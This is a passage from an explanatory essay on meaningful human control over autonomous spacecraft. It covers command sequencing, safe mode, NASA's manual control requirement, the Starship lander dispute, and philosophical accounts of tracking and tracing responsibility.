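# Meaningful human control over autonomous spacecraft, from design to disposal

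## Why spacecraft act without waiting for people

Meaningful human control requires that people keep real influence over an autonomous system and can answer for what it does. Campaigners first demanded it for weapons. Many spacecraft spend long stretches out of touch with their operators, and what they do during that time depends on software that people wrote, tested and approved beforehand. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what would satisfy the requirement in these conditions.

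### The path of a command

Most commands to spacecraft are routine. *Flight Operations*, from LASP, a space laboratory at the University of Colorado, gives three examples: switching an instrument on or off, tilting the solar panels and pointing an instrument at a target.

NASA's *Chapter 15*, part of the agency's introduction to space flight, describes how a scientist's request, such as one for a picture of Jupiter next month, reaches a spacecraft. The scientist submits a command and a time for carrying it out, and the engineers in charge of the craft's subsystems submit theirs. A sequencing team puts these in time order to build a sequence, a list of timed commands that typically covers a week, a month or more. Before transmission, the flight team debates, checks and simulates the sequence, and then software merges it with the antenna schedule and adjusts it for light time, which is how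 long a signal takes to travel one way between Earth and the spacecraft. NASA's survey of ground systems for small satellites puts the probe New Horizons 7 billion kilometres away, which works out to a light time of about six and a half hours.

Commands then travel to the spacecraft by radio, over the uplink. They must be sent during a contact window, a period in which a ground station can exchange signals with the craft. Deep-space mission teams negotiate these windows months or even years before launch. A station operator sets up the antenna, and the mission controller, whom staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory call the "Ace", sends the file. The Ace has to know where the craft will be when the signal arrives, one light time later, because by then the craft may have passed behind a planet or turned its antenna away.

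Flight teams also often send commands for immediate execution. This gives people more direct control over the spacecraft, but NASA regards it as the riskier method. A controller may pick the wrong file from a set with similar names, and a file built in haste may contain a mistake. Some projects forbid controllers to type commands straight into the uplink, because a single typing error could harm the mission.

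According to NASA's *Chapter 11*, a spacecraft's central computer stores the command sequence and starts most commands when the onboard clock, a simple counter, reaches the number attached to each. In December 2000, as Cassini passed Jupiter on its way to Saturn, its sequence had both cameras start at one clock count and an ultraviolet instrument three ticks later, within the same second. No one on Earth triggered these actions at that moment. The computer then collects measurements (switch positions, voltages, temperatures, pressures), stamps them with the clock count, and either transmits them or stores them until an antenna is free.

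The Ace compares this returning stream, called telemetry, with a list of expected events. If the signal disappears, the Ace checks the list to see whether the loss was planned. If it wasn't, the Ace rules out false alarms, opens a response plan the project approved in advance, and phones the relevant experts at any hour. By then the news is at least one light time old, and a correction takes another light time to reach the spacecraft.

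Something may break before people can respond, so spacecraft can put themselves into safe mode, a minimal state in which they wait for instructions. Under the design practice in NASA's *Fault Protection*, the craft ends its stored command sequence, cuts power to everything inessential, and keeps the uplink and, with some exceptions, the downlink working. Engineers usually put a basic version of safe mode in permanent memory, where a runaway program cannot damage it. On the Venus probe Magellan, this version took up one kilobyte. Safe mode leaves the problem for people to solve, so it works only while waiting is safe. Waiting would not be safe halfway through an engine burn that has to put the craft into orbit.

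### Automation and autonomy

A spacecraft that follows a timed list of commands or drops into safe mode is acting without people only in a rather limited sense. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) counts a system as autonomous if it can reach its goals without anything outside it directing what it does. It adds that autonomy is not the same as automation or artificial intelligence, though it may use both. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by what triggers their behaviour. An automated system runs a fixed procedure when it receives defined inputs, and it performs correctly only if conditions match what its programmers anticipated. An autonomous system monitors itself and its surroundings and works out which actions suit its current goals.

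The command-loss timer is a good example of automation. It counts down from a set value, such as a week, and restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it reaches zero, the software switches to spare hardware, on the assumption that the receiver or something near it has failed. The response is always the same, even if the receiver is fine and the ground team sent nothing.

An autonomous imaging satellite might be instructed to photograph as many of forty sites as its battery allows. If one instrument fails, the onboard planning software drops the sites that needed it, reorders the rest and continues. People set the goal and the constraints, but nobody wrote or approved the revised list.

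The line between automatic and autonomous systems is not sharp. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, decline to define autonomy and instead treat it as a sliding scale, which they divide into six levels for lawmakers and the public. The line also does not separate predictable systems from unpredictable ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, criticise the British Ministry of Defence for holding that anyone who knows the rules of an automatic system can foresee its outputs. They point out that a rule-following machine's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, which are hard to predict. They add that some machines act on sensor readings without any hand-written rules. On a spacecraft, such software is a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training.

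### Distance, gaps, fleets and jamming

Distance is the oldest reason for giving a spacecraft some independence. NASA notes that signal travel time makes it physically impossible for a ground team to respond immediately to a fault. Baker and Phillips add that nobody can normally go and repair the hardware, so damage that spreads while a message is in transit tends to be permanent. Distance matters much less near Earth, since a signal covers the 36,000 kilometres to a geostationary satellite in about an eighth of a second.

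Satellites near Earth have a different problem: they are often below the horizon of their ground stations. Suder reports in a small-satellite conference paper that STF-1, which orbits about 500 kilometres up, is in view of its ground station in Virginia four to six times a day. Each pass lasts roughly ten minutes, for a total of about an hour a day at most. Actual contact is shorter because the antenna also serves other satellites and works mainly on weekdays. Relay satellites can fill the gaps, but at lower data rates. NASA reports that current relays in low orbit carry 9.6 kilobits per second or less, compared with 3 megabits per second or more for a small satellite that communicates directly with the ground.

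Spacecraft also act without waiting for people because there are now so many of them. Satellites used to be built individually for specific jobs, but Baker and Phillips describe constellations of mass-produced satellites as now normal. They say the aim of autonomy is to replace the human operator or at least reduce the workload. A thousand satellites with the same passes as STF-1 would generate at least 40,000 minutes of contact a day, enough to occupy 28 controllers around the clock if one person watched each pass. Those controllers would still see each satellite for less than an hour a day.

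The last reason is that an enemy can stop operators from commanding a satellite by jamming the uplink with radio noise, without touching the satellite itself. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that autonomy may be highly attractive to armed forces where communication is impossible, lost or jammed, and asked how anyone could exercise human control in such conditions.

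Of these reasons, only light time cannot be changed. More antennas and relays would shorten the gaps in contact, and an operator with a thousand satellites could hire more staff. If it does not, its satellites act alone partly because someone chose the cheaper arrangement. That may be a good decision, but whoever made it can be asked to defend it.

### From requirements to disposal

People act on a spacecraft long before it flies. The stages of its life, from requirements to disposal, make up its lifecycle.

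| Stage | Who acts | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Designers, with the mission's sponsors | What the craft must achieve, and what it must never do |
| Design | Designers | Which actions the software may take alone |
| Test | Testers | Whether the craft meets its requirements and serves its purpose |
| Launch approval | The approving official; regulators | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable; whether the craft may fly and transmit |
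| Operation | Flight controllers; the crew, if there is one | Plans, commands and responses to faults |
| Software updates | Designers, testers and flight controllers | What changes in the craft's behaviour after launch |
| Disposal | Flight controllers; regulators | When and how the craft leaves service |

Regulators exercise much of their control over a spacecraft before launch. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission licenses private users of radio frequencies, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration handles government users. Both coordinate with the International Telecommunication Union. The satellite and the ground station each need a licence. The process can take months, and the operator has to complete it before launch.

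The table simplifies real missions, in which design and testing continue after launch. Engineers modify and test flight software during the cruise to a planet, which can last years. As a last test before Cassini reached Saturn, its team had the spacecraft run the actual command sequence for entering orbit, slightly modified to leave out steps such as the rocket firings.

### Where the phrase came from

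The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about drones. It appears in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a small non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. A minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons systems would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal.

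Article 36 replied that the minister's promise settled very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense. The group therefore called for "meaningful" control, which required that the people responsible have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, that a positive human action start the attack, and that those people be accountable for the result. These conditions applied to each individual attack, so a person who launched a machine that went on to make several attacks, each needing its own timely consideration, would not have meaningful control over them.

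Governments quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". It emerged as a major theme in May 2014, when delegations from 87 countries met under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* reports that five of them (Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland) strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks. States had shown much less interest in an outright ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer several explanations for the difference. Anyone can understand the phrase without technical knowledge. It also let diplomats stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask instead how much control people should have over weapons of any kind. And it had what Amoroso and Tamburrini call "constructive ambiguity", which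 allowed governments that disagreed on most other points to endorse it.

Different actors could endorse "meaningful human control" because they meant different things by it. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that speakers were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could take the control to be over the weapon, its critical functions or the single attack. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others thought that a well-designed, reliable and predictable system was already under control. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), written for Article 36, acknowledged that different actors were using the phrase in different ways. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) listed among the open issues what the control is over and how far designers can program it into the machine. UNIDIR did not think this made the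 phrase unusable, since the law of war has long relied on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Although the vagueness helped the phrase spread, it does not help anyone draft a rule. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, still without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

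The unit of human control is harder to define for spacecraft than for weapons. Article 36 had a natural unit, the attack, but a science probe has no equally obvious one. The unit could be one command, a month's sequence, a type of manoeuvre or the whole mission.

### In, on and out of the loop

Older terms describe the person's role. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if they watch and can stop or change what it does. People are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

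UNIDIR found the term "loop" somewhat ambiguous, and the ambiguity is clear in spacecraft operations. A flight team that approves a month's sequence could be described as in the loop because it has approved every action, but it did so weeks earlier, based on a forecast of conditions, and may have no contact window in which to withdraw its approval. The same satellite can have a controller on the loop during a ten-minute pass and then nobody in or on the loop for the next several hours.

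There are three competing views of what meaningful human control over an autonomous spacecraft requires. The first is that a person must be able to decide or step in while the outcome can still be changed. The second is that the craft's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understands both the craft and their own responsibility for it, whether or not anybody is watching. The third is that people exercise control mainly before launch, through the requirements, tests and limits they set. Supporters of these views disagree about how much time communication delays really leave for a decision, whether people can specify their intentions before flight, and whether onboard limits will hold when nobody is watching. They also disagree about whether supervisors on Earth keep real power over a mission, and who is responsible for the craft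 in law and in war.

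## The view that a person must be able to decide or step in

Supporters of live control believe that people control a spacecraft only while someone can still change what it is about to do. That person may make the decisions (in the loop) or supervise and step in when needed (on the loop). Supporters accept that careful programming and thorough testing help, but they think neither can replace a person, because engineers cannot test for a situation nobody has thought of.

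### What a person adds

NASA accepts part of this argument. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) sets out the engineering rules for human-rating, the process of certifying spacecraft as safe enough to carry people. In it, NASA concedes that proving complex software will never behave dangerously is very difficult, so it requires every crewed spacecraft to have some way of limiting the harm if the software does. That safeguard could be another program, but a program written by the same team may have the same flaws, whereas a pilot can sometimes deal with a fault that no programmer expected.

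Amoroso and Tamburrini add that machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would hardly make. So even a system that makes fewer errors than people on average may make a few disastrous ones that a person would have caught. Amoroso and Tamburrini call a person who catches them a "fail-safe actor". This is a reason to pair people with machines, but the pairing only works if the person can see what the machine is doing.

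A person with a veto can also be held to account for how they use it. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians. To convict anyone of a war crime, a court generally needs proof of intent or knowledge. The commander can argue that nobody could have foreseen the error, while the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each argue that they played only a small part. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that everyone may escape criminal responsibility. If someone had to approve the strike, a court could at least ask what that person knew and why they approved it.

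Their last argument is about dignity. A decision to take a life should come from a moral agent, and a machine isn't one.

These arguments were made about weapons, and some apply to spacecraft better than others. The argument from dignity hardly applies to a mapping satellite, because photographing the wrong valley is not a decision about whether someone lives. War crimes are also unlikely in most missions. The fail-safe argument applies almost unchanged, since a collision in orbit is as irreversible as a missile strike, and it becomes very strong when there is a crew on board.

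### Article 36's four elements

The closest thing this view has to a checklist comes from Article 36 (2016), which wrote it for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons. It has four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Users know what responses to expect and understand how it works, and when it fails it does so without causing the outcomes they most want to avoid.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting in which it will operate.
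- A person makes a timely judgement and acts on it, and somebody can still intervene in time afterwards.
- A framework of accountability covers the commander and also the organisations that build and maintain the technology and supply the information.

Article 36 does not specify how much of each element is enough. It offers the list as a framework for negotiation.

Only the third element strictly requires live control, and designers could do much of the work on the others before launch. Article 36 insists on live control because information becomes outdated. The longer a machine runs alone, and the larger the area it covers, the less its user can know about what it will encounter. People or objects may enter the area, or the commander's aims may change. This comparison holds only between equally complex settings. Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better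 than a small area of land.

Navigators can predict a probe's path through empty space weeks ahead, but a spacecraft's path is much harder to predict in the last hundred metres before it reaches another satellite. How long a spacecraft operates on its own is therefore a poor measure, by itself, of how much control its operators have lost.

Article 36 bases its demand for human control over each attack on the law of war, and it rejects the idea that programmers can build the necessary judgement into the machine beforehand. It also worries that if weapons can operate alone for longer, armed forces may start to treat a whole operation as one attack and approve it only once. Satellite operators face a similar temptation to approve a year of collision avoidance for an entire fleet instead of one manoeuvre at a time.

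### Rules that set the degree of control

The amount of human control needed may depend on the job. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single formula suits all weapons. A ban on every kind of autonomy would outlaw Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and which few people object to. Requiring human control only at the planning stage would permit the Israeli Harpy, which can search an area for up to nine hours for radars to destroy, even though civilians may enter the area in that time.

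They propose if-then "bridge rules". The "if" part describes what the system is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of human control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a satellite approaching another.

| Level | For a weapon | For an approaching satellite |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A person picks the destination and commands each movement |
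| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Software suggests several paths and a person chooses |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Software selects a path and a person must approve it |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | The satellite flies the approach while a person supervises and can abort |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks, following goals set beforehand | The satellite flies the approach, following goals set beforehand |

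The default is L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions at L3 or L4 for particular systems and uses. For example, a purely defensive weapon that attacks only objects could operate at L4 in a sufficiently orderly setting. Features that make behaviour harder to predict, such as learned decision-making, favour L1 or L2.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless operators confine the machine to so small a space and so short a time that its choices can still be reliably traced to them. They would not extend this exception to the British Brimstone missile, which can search for its own target inside a box that an operator has drawn. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified for Afghanistan so that a person could select the target by laser, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement there.

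A bridge rule for a satellite approaching another might read as follows:

*IF the satellite is visiting an uncrewed satellite whose owner has agreed to the visit, AND the target is steady, no third spacecraft is near and the radio link will last for the whole approach, AND the navigation software follows hand-written rules and has worked on earlier flights, THEN the satellite may fly the approach itself while a trained controller watches and can stop it (L4).*

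If the target is tumbling or has people on board, or if a learned controller does the steering, the rule no longer applies and a person should take a larger part. The rule also needs a provision for a lost link, because without one the satellite would drop to L5 mid-approach. The obvious provision is for the satellite to back away to a safe distance. It would then be acting alone on instructions that people gave it earlier, so even a rule for live control relies partly on decisions made before the approach begins.

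### NASA's manual control requirement

NASA has made live control an engineering requirement for its own crews. Under section 4.5.1 of the 2023 standard, a crew must be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft" (attitude is the direction the spacecraft points). NASA moved this text unchanged from chapter 3 of the older NPR 8705.2C.

The requirement covers nearly all phases of flight, though accounts of it often say it covers all of them. NASA makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres) of a launch if heat and structural loads would leave a pilot no choice but to follow the computer's guidance. The requirement also doesn't apply when nothing is steering the spacecraft, such as when it is hanging from parachutes.

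NASA defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and fly the spacecraft on any path it is capable of. The most robust design gives the crew an independent flight control system, which still works if the normal one fails. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automated guidance and send their own commands to the normal flight control system. NASA does not accept a design that limits the crew to choices offered by the automated guidance, such as a lander whose crew can only choose among landing sites proposed by the computer.

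The controls also have to be usable. Test pilots grade how easily a craft handles on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, and NASA normally requires a grade of 1 to 3 for a crewed spacecraft in working order. The crew need displays, windows, video or other tools that show them what the craft is doing, and NASA wants engineers to check these in a cockpit.

NASA does not assume that people always do better than machines. Its crews must be able to override automatic changes of mode, including automatic aborts, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. During launch, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically if it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, since there is no time to ask anyone. The crew and the ground team can also start an abort, because they may have information that the automatic system lacks. NASA also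 requires spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent mistake by an operator.

Designers have to plan early for a person to be able to decide or step in. NASA makes human-rating part of a spacecraft's lifecycle from design to disposal, and an independent flight control system would be very hard to add shortly before launch.

### Hold points on the way to a space station

When an uncrewed spacecraft manoeuvres close to a crewed one, NASA requires that the crew be able to monitor its path and send it at least three commands. "Hold" stops it, "continue" lets it proceed, and "breakout" makes it abandon the approach. The crew can leave the steering to the uncrewed spacecraft's software and still decide whether it comes any closer.

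These commands are most useful when planners divide the approach into stages, as they do for visits to the International Space Station. Between stages, the visiting spacecraft waits at a set position, called a hold point, while people check its condition and path. It needs their permission to continue. Of the five levels, approval at a hold point is L3, and the crew's supervision of the flight between hold points is L4.

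Slow flight gives people more time to step in. A visiting spacecraft that covers the last 30 metres at 10 centimetres a second takes five minutes. If a crew member needs a minute to notice a problem and decide what to do, the spacecraft moves only six metres closer. A lander descending at 10 metres a second would fall 600 metres in that time.

NASA has a similar rule for the Moon. A crew on the surface must be able to watch an uncrewed spacecraft landing within their safety zone and send it any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe. But a descending lander cannot wait at a hold point for long, because it burns propellant to stay up. The crew aboard can take over or abort, but they cannot stop to think first. NASA and one of its contractors disagree about what the crew must be able to do during a lunar landing.

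### The dispute over the Starship lander

NASA is paying SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop landers that will carry astronauts to the Moon in its Artemis programme. SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship spacecraft. On 10 March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's auditor, published report IG-26-004 on the two contracts. The auditors praised NASA's cost control but raised several concerns about crew safety.

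One concern was manual control, which the auditors described as a key element of the lander's human-rating certification and part of an essential strategy for crew survival, according to the news site ArcaMax. NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether SpaceX's design meets the intent of the manual control requirement. SpaceX has said it will comply, but *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), an article on SpacePolicyOnline, quotes the auditors' finding that NASA's tracking of the risk shows "a worsening trend".

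The auditors were also worried about timing, because the programme is approaching its critical design review, at which engineers examine the detailed design before the project commits to building it. They warned that if the two sides have no concrete solution by then, the review "may lock in automation as the only available landing method", or SpaceX might have to make late and costly design changes. They thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement in order to keep to the schedule.

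NASA has granted SpaceX such a waiver before, for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. Lega Nerd's *La NASA e SpaceX litigano sui controlli manuali di Starship* (2026) reports that SpaceX had wanted to rely on touchscreens in that capsule, while NASA wanted the astronauts to have more direct control. They compromised on manual controls built into the touchscreens. Crew Dragon's astronauts can therefore fly it by hand, though presumably not to the full extent the requirement demands.

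The auditors did not think the Dragon waiver was a good precedent for Starship. SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before Dragon carried people, and Starship will have no comparable record of lunar landings. Every crewed Apollo landing had manual control as a backup. Blue Origin had yet to make key decisions about manual control when the auditors wrote.

Landing near the lunar south pole will be difficult. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* reports that slopes there reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the lander to tolerate a tilt of 8 degrees. The Starship lander, which is 171 feet (52 metres) tall, could tip over. NASA's threshold for the risk of losing the crew during lunar operations is about 1 in 40, and the agency has no way to rescue astronauts stranded on the Moon.

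The auditors recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers, and NASA agreed. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement in the present tense. Artemis III is now a test in Earth orbit, planned for 2027, and the first landing has moved to Artemis IV in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will not choose between the two landers until tests make the choice obvious. In November, Dinner's *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026) still treated Starship as only a possible lander for Artemis IV. NASA could therefore avoid the dispute by choosing Blue Origin, if Blue Origin's own decisions about manual control prove acceptable.

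If NASA did grant a waiver, someone would still be answerable. The NASA Administrator personally grants human-rating certification, and NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* holds the agency ultimately responsible for the crew's safety. But the Administrator would answer for a general decision to accept the risk, made months or years earlier, and no pilot would have had a chance to decide what to do about the boulder under the landing leg.

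### The case for automation

SpaceX can point to its Dragon capsule, which has performed all of its dockings with the space station autonomously, according to ArcaMax. NASA OIG counted 12 completed crewed missions after Dragon's certification in 2020. This record is encouraging but short. A system that failed one time in five would get through 12 flights without a failure about 7 per cent of the time. Dragon's cargo flights make the record longer, but they provide little evidence about landing on the Moon. Starship made its 13th test flight in July 2026, according to CBS News' *SpaceX's giant Super Heavy-Starship rocket blasts off on key test flight* (2026), and none of those flights included a lunar landing.

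Boeing's Starliner capsule offers some evidence for letting people step in. It has manual control, which ArcaMax reports helped its astronauts to counter faults in flight. This is only one case, and NASA has not yet certified Starliner, whose test flights revealed helium leaks and propulsion failures. A more reliable spacecraft might never have needed the pilots' help, but nobody knew beforehand exactly which faults Starliner would have.

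A more general argument for automation comes from road vehicles. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on weapons and on cars. It distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the degree to which people can trust the machine's performance. The Department of Defense wants commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Transportation no longer assumes that a car needs a human driver, because it expects benefits from removing one. If automated landings proved safer than manual ones, requiring a pilot could lead to avoidable deaths.

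But that argument is about averages, and NASA's requirement still allows automation for normal landings, as long as the crew can take over. Manual controls do add cost and complexity, and a frightened pilot may take over from a computer that was working properly. Simulator trials and flight data could help show whether this happens more often than a successful rescue, but too few spacecraft have carried people to settle the question.

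### A button that nobody can use

Even if people are sometimes useful, critics of live control can object that a right to intervene may be worthless in practice. A controller with an abort button has control in name only if they have no time to press it or cannot tell whether the spacecraft is in trouble.

Supporters of live control made this point themselves. One of Article 36's starting premises was that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The United States delegation similarly told a UN expert group, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". But it drew a different conclusion, that people can also exercise their judgement through automation.

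Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a definition of control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. A working abort button seems to meet this definition, but Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the person must also be confident about which situation they are in. If a controller's screen shows a steady approach while the satellite is drifting sideways, the controller has no reason to press the button, even though it works.

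Amoroso and Tamburrini warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's decisions too much, and report that it gets worse when a person's only job is to override decisions the machine has already made. They expect that as weapons get faster, supervision at L4 will give people only an illusion of control. A controller watching many satellites from the ground may face the same problem.

A veto that a person cannot use in practice could be worse than no veto, because investigators could blame that person for an accident. They would find that a trained person had the authority to stop the spacecraft and did not use it. They might then look less closely at the managers who gave that person a confusing display and only eight seconds to act.

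Defenders of live control reply that this is an objection to bad controls. Article 36 asks for accurate information as well as a chance to intervene, and NASA grades how the spacecraft handles and wants the displays tested. Amoroso and Tamburrini want designers to build systems that people can understand and that can explain their choices, and they want operators trained to know where the machine is likely to fail. An abort button that meets none of these conditions does not satisfy the defenders' view.

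They can also reply that planners have some choice over how much time is available for a decision. Planners can slow an approach, add a hold point or wait for a longer contact window. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, one advantage of human control over weapons is that it ties the pace of attacks to the speed at which people can think. This is a good reply for a satellite visiting another satellite, since allowing more time mainly requires propellant, staff and a few extra hours.

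This view works less well for a spacecraft that is far from Earth and must act at once. A probe firing its engine to enter orbit around another planet cannot stop halfway to wait for permission. A strict supporter of live control would have to say that nobody has meaningful control over that burn, and so would have to object to much of planetary exploration. A more flexible supporter could use Amoroso and Tamburrini's qualification for very tightly confined machines. The flight team chose the time, direction and length of the burn, so its result can be traced to them. But if that is enough for control, then the limits people set beforehand provide it in this case, and nobody needs to be able to step in.

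## The view that control means answering to human reasons

An engine burn that nobody can interrupt may still do exactly what the flight team has reason to want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed this idea into a theory of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about weapons, with self-driving cars as a second example, but intended the theory to cover autonomous systems in general.

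### From free will to machines

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can be responsible for an action if genes, upbringing and circumstances caused it. Libertarians about free will answer that people have a special power to escape such causes. Sceptics answer that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an action that has causes, as long as the person controlled it in the right way.

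Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it allows that people can remain responsible for the results of decisions they hand to machines. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing over a decision might by itself end that responsibility.

This view starts from "guidance control", a theory that the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. It sets two conditions on the process that leads a person to act. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would, in a wide enough range of cases, change what the person does. Severe agoraphobia can prevent this, because it may leave someone unable to go outside to help an injured stranger even though they know they ought to. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important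 matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still responsible for the decision.

Fischer and Ravizza were describing processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines. For example, a flight team that lets onboard software pick a route has made the software part of how the team decides. In the extended theory, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

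### Tracking

To meet the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. The system has to detect the relevant facts, such as whether children are near a target, and its behaviour has to change when people's reasons change.

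On this view, control depends on how the system would behave if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer win match point at Wimbledon and conclude that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which he also won. Later that day he wins this year's final too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know he was the champion, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

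A machine can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, it would have to classify them correctly against many kinds of background.

The tracking condition does not require the machine to have general moral understanding, and designers can set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be. A system that meets the condition is not necessarily good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks the relevant reasons, which are the commander's bad ones.

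### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

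The idea comes from ordinary cases in which someone is responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. With complex machines, other people can also be responsible. A pilot ought to check before a flight that the cockpit systems will allow them to do their duty, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did careless work, that person may be responsible for a crash. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that operators can check without undue difficulty.

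Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only to find someone to blame afterwards.

### A joystick is not enough

Neither condition requires a live link. A spacecraft can respond properly to its team's reasons while it is behind a planet, and the person who understands it may have come to understand it before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a controller need not be close to the effects in space or time.

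They think human supervision can still be necessary. In their view, the robots of 2018 could not recognise much of what the law of war requires soldiers to consider, so a robot that started attacks unsupervised in a disorderly environment would not be under meaningful human control. If a machine cannot recognise a relevant reason, a person who can may have to be in the loop, and a live link to that person is then one way to achieve tracking.

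Direct control by a human also isn't enough by itself. An operator on Earth might drive a rover on the Moon with a joystick, using a map that is out of date. Trying to avoid a crater that isn't there, she steers towards a real one. The rover follows her commands but fails the tracking condition, because its path doesn't respond to her reason for steering, which is to avoid craters. She also wrongly believes that the rover will stop by itself at a steep drop. If nobody else in the project both knows about the fault and accepts responsibility for it, the rover fails the tracing condition too.

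Staff changes can have a similar effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high. It works well enough for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told. On a space mission that outlasts its builders' careers, there is plenty of time for this sort of knowledge to be lost.

### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, examined this problem in cars that can drive themselves part of the time. They compared the account with a standard model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the car. They worried that under this model a person could count as in control merely because the car was following their general plan, even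 if they did not understand how it did so. The model also treats human and artificial controllers alike, although only people can be morally responsible.

They instead arrange reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences the machine's behaviour. A near reason, such as a rock in front of the wheel, concerns the current manoeuvre. A distant reason, such as the mission's purpose or the law, concerns why the machine is moving at all or what it may do anywhere. Near reasons are often simpler and closer in time to the action.

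A car that obeys traffic lights responds to the people who made the traffic rules, even though none of them is in the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore think that humans can have more control over a vehicle while driving it less, if it responds well to designers, policymakers and society. They also treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, whereas the original account presented them as necessary conditions.

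The scale suits spacecraft well. Signal delay and gaps in contact mostly keep people from acting on near reasons. For example, a rover can drive onto a rock before anyone on Earth sees it. Delays and gaps matter much less for the mission's purpose or the law, which usually change over months or years.

### A rover with two routes

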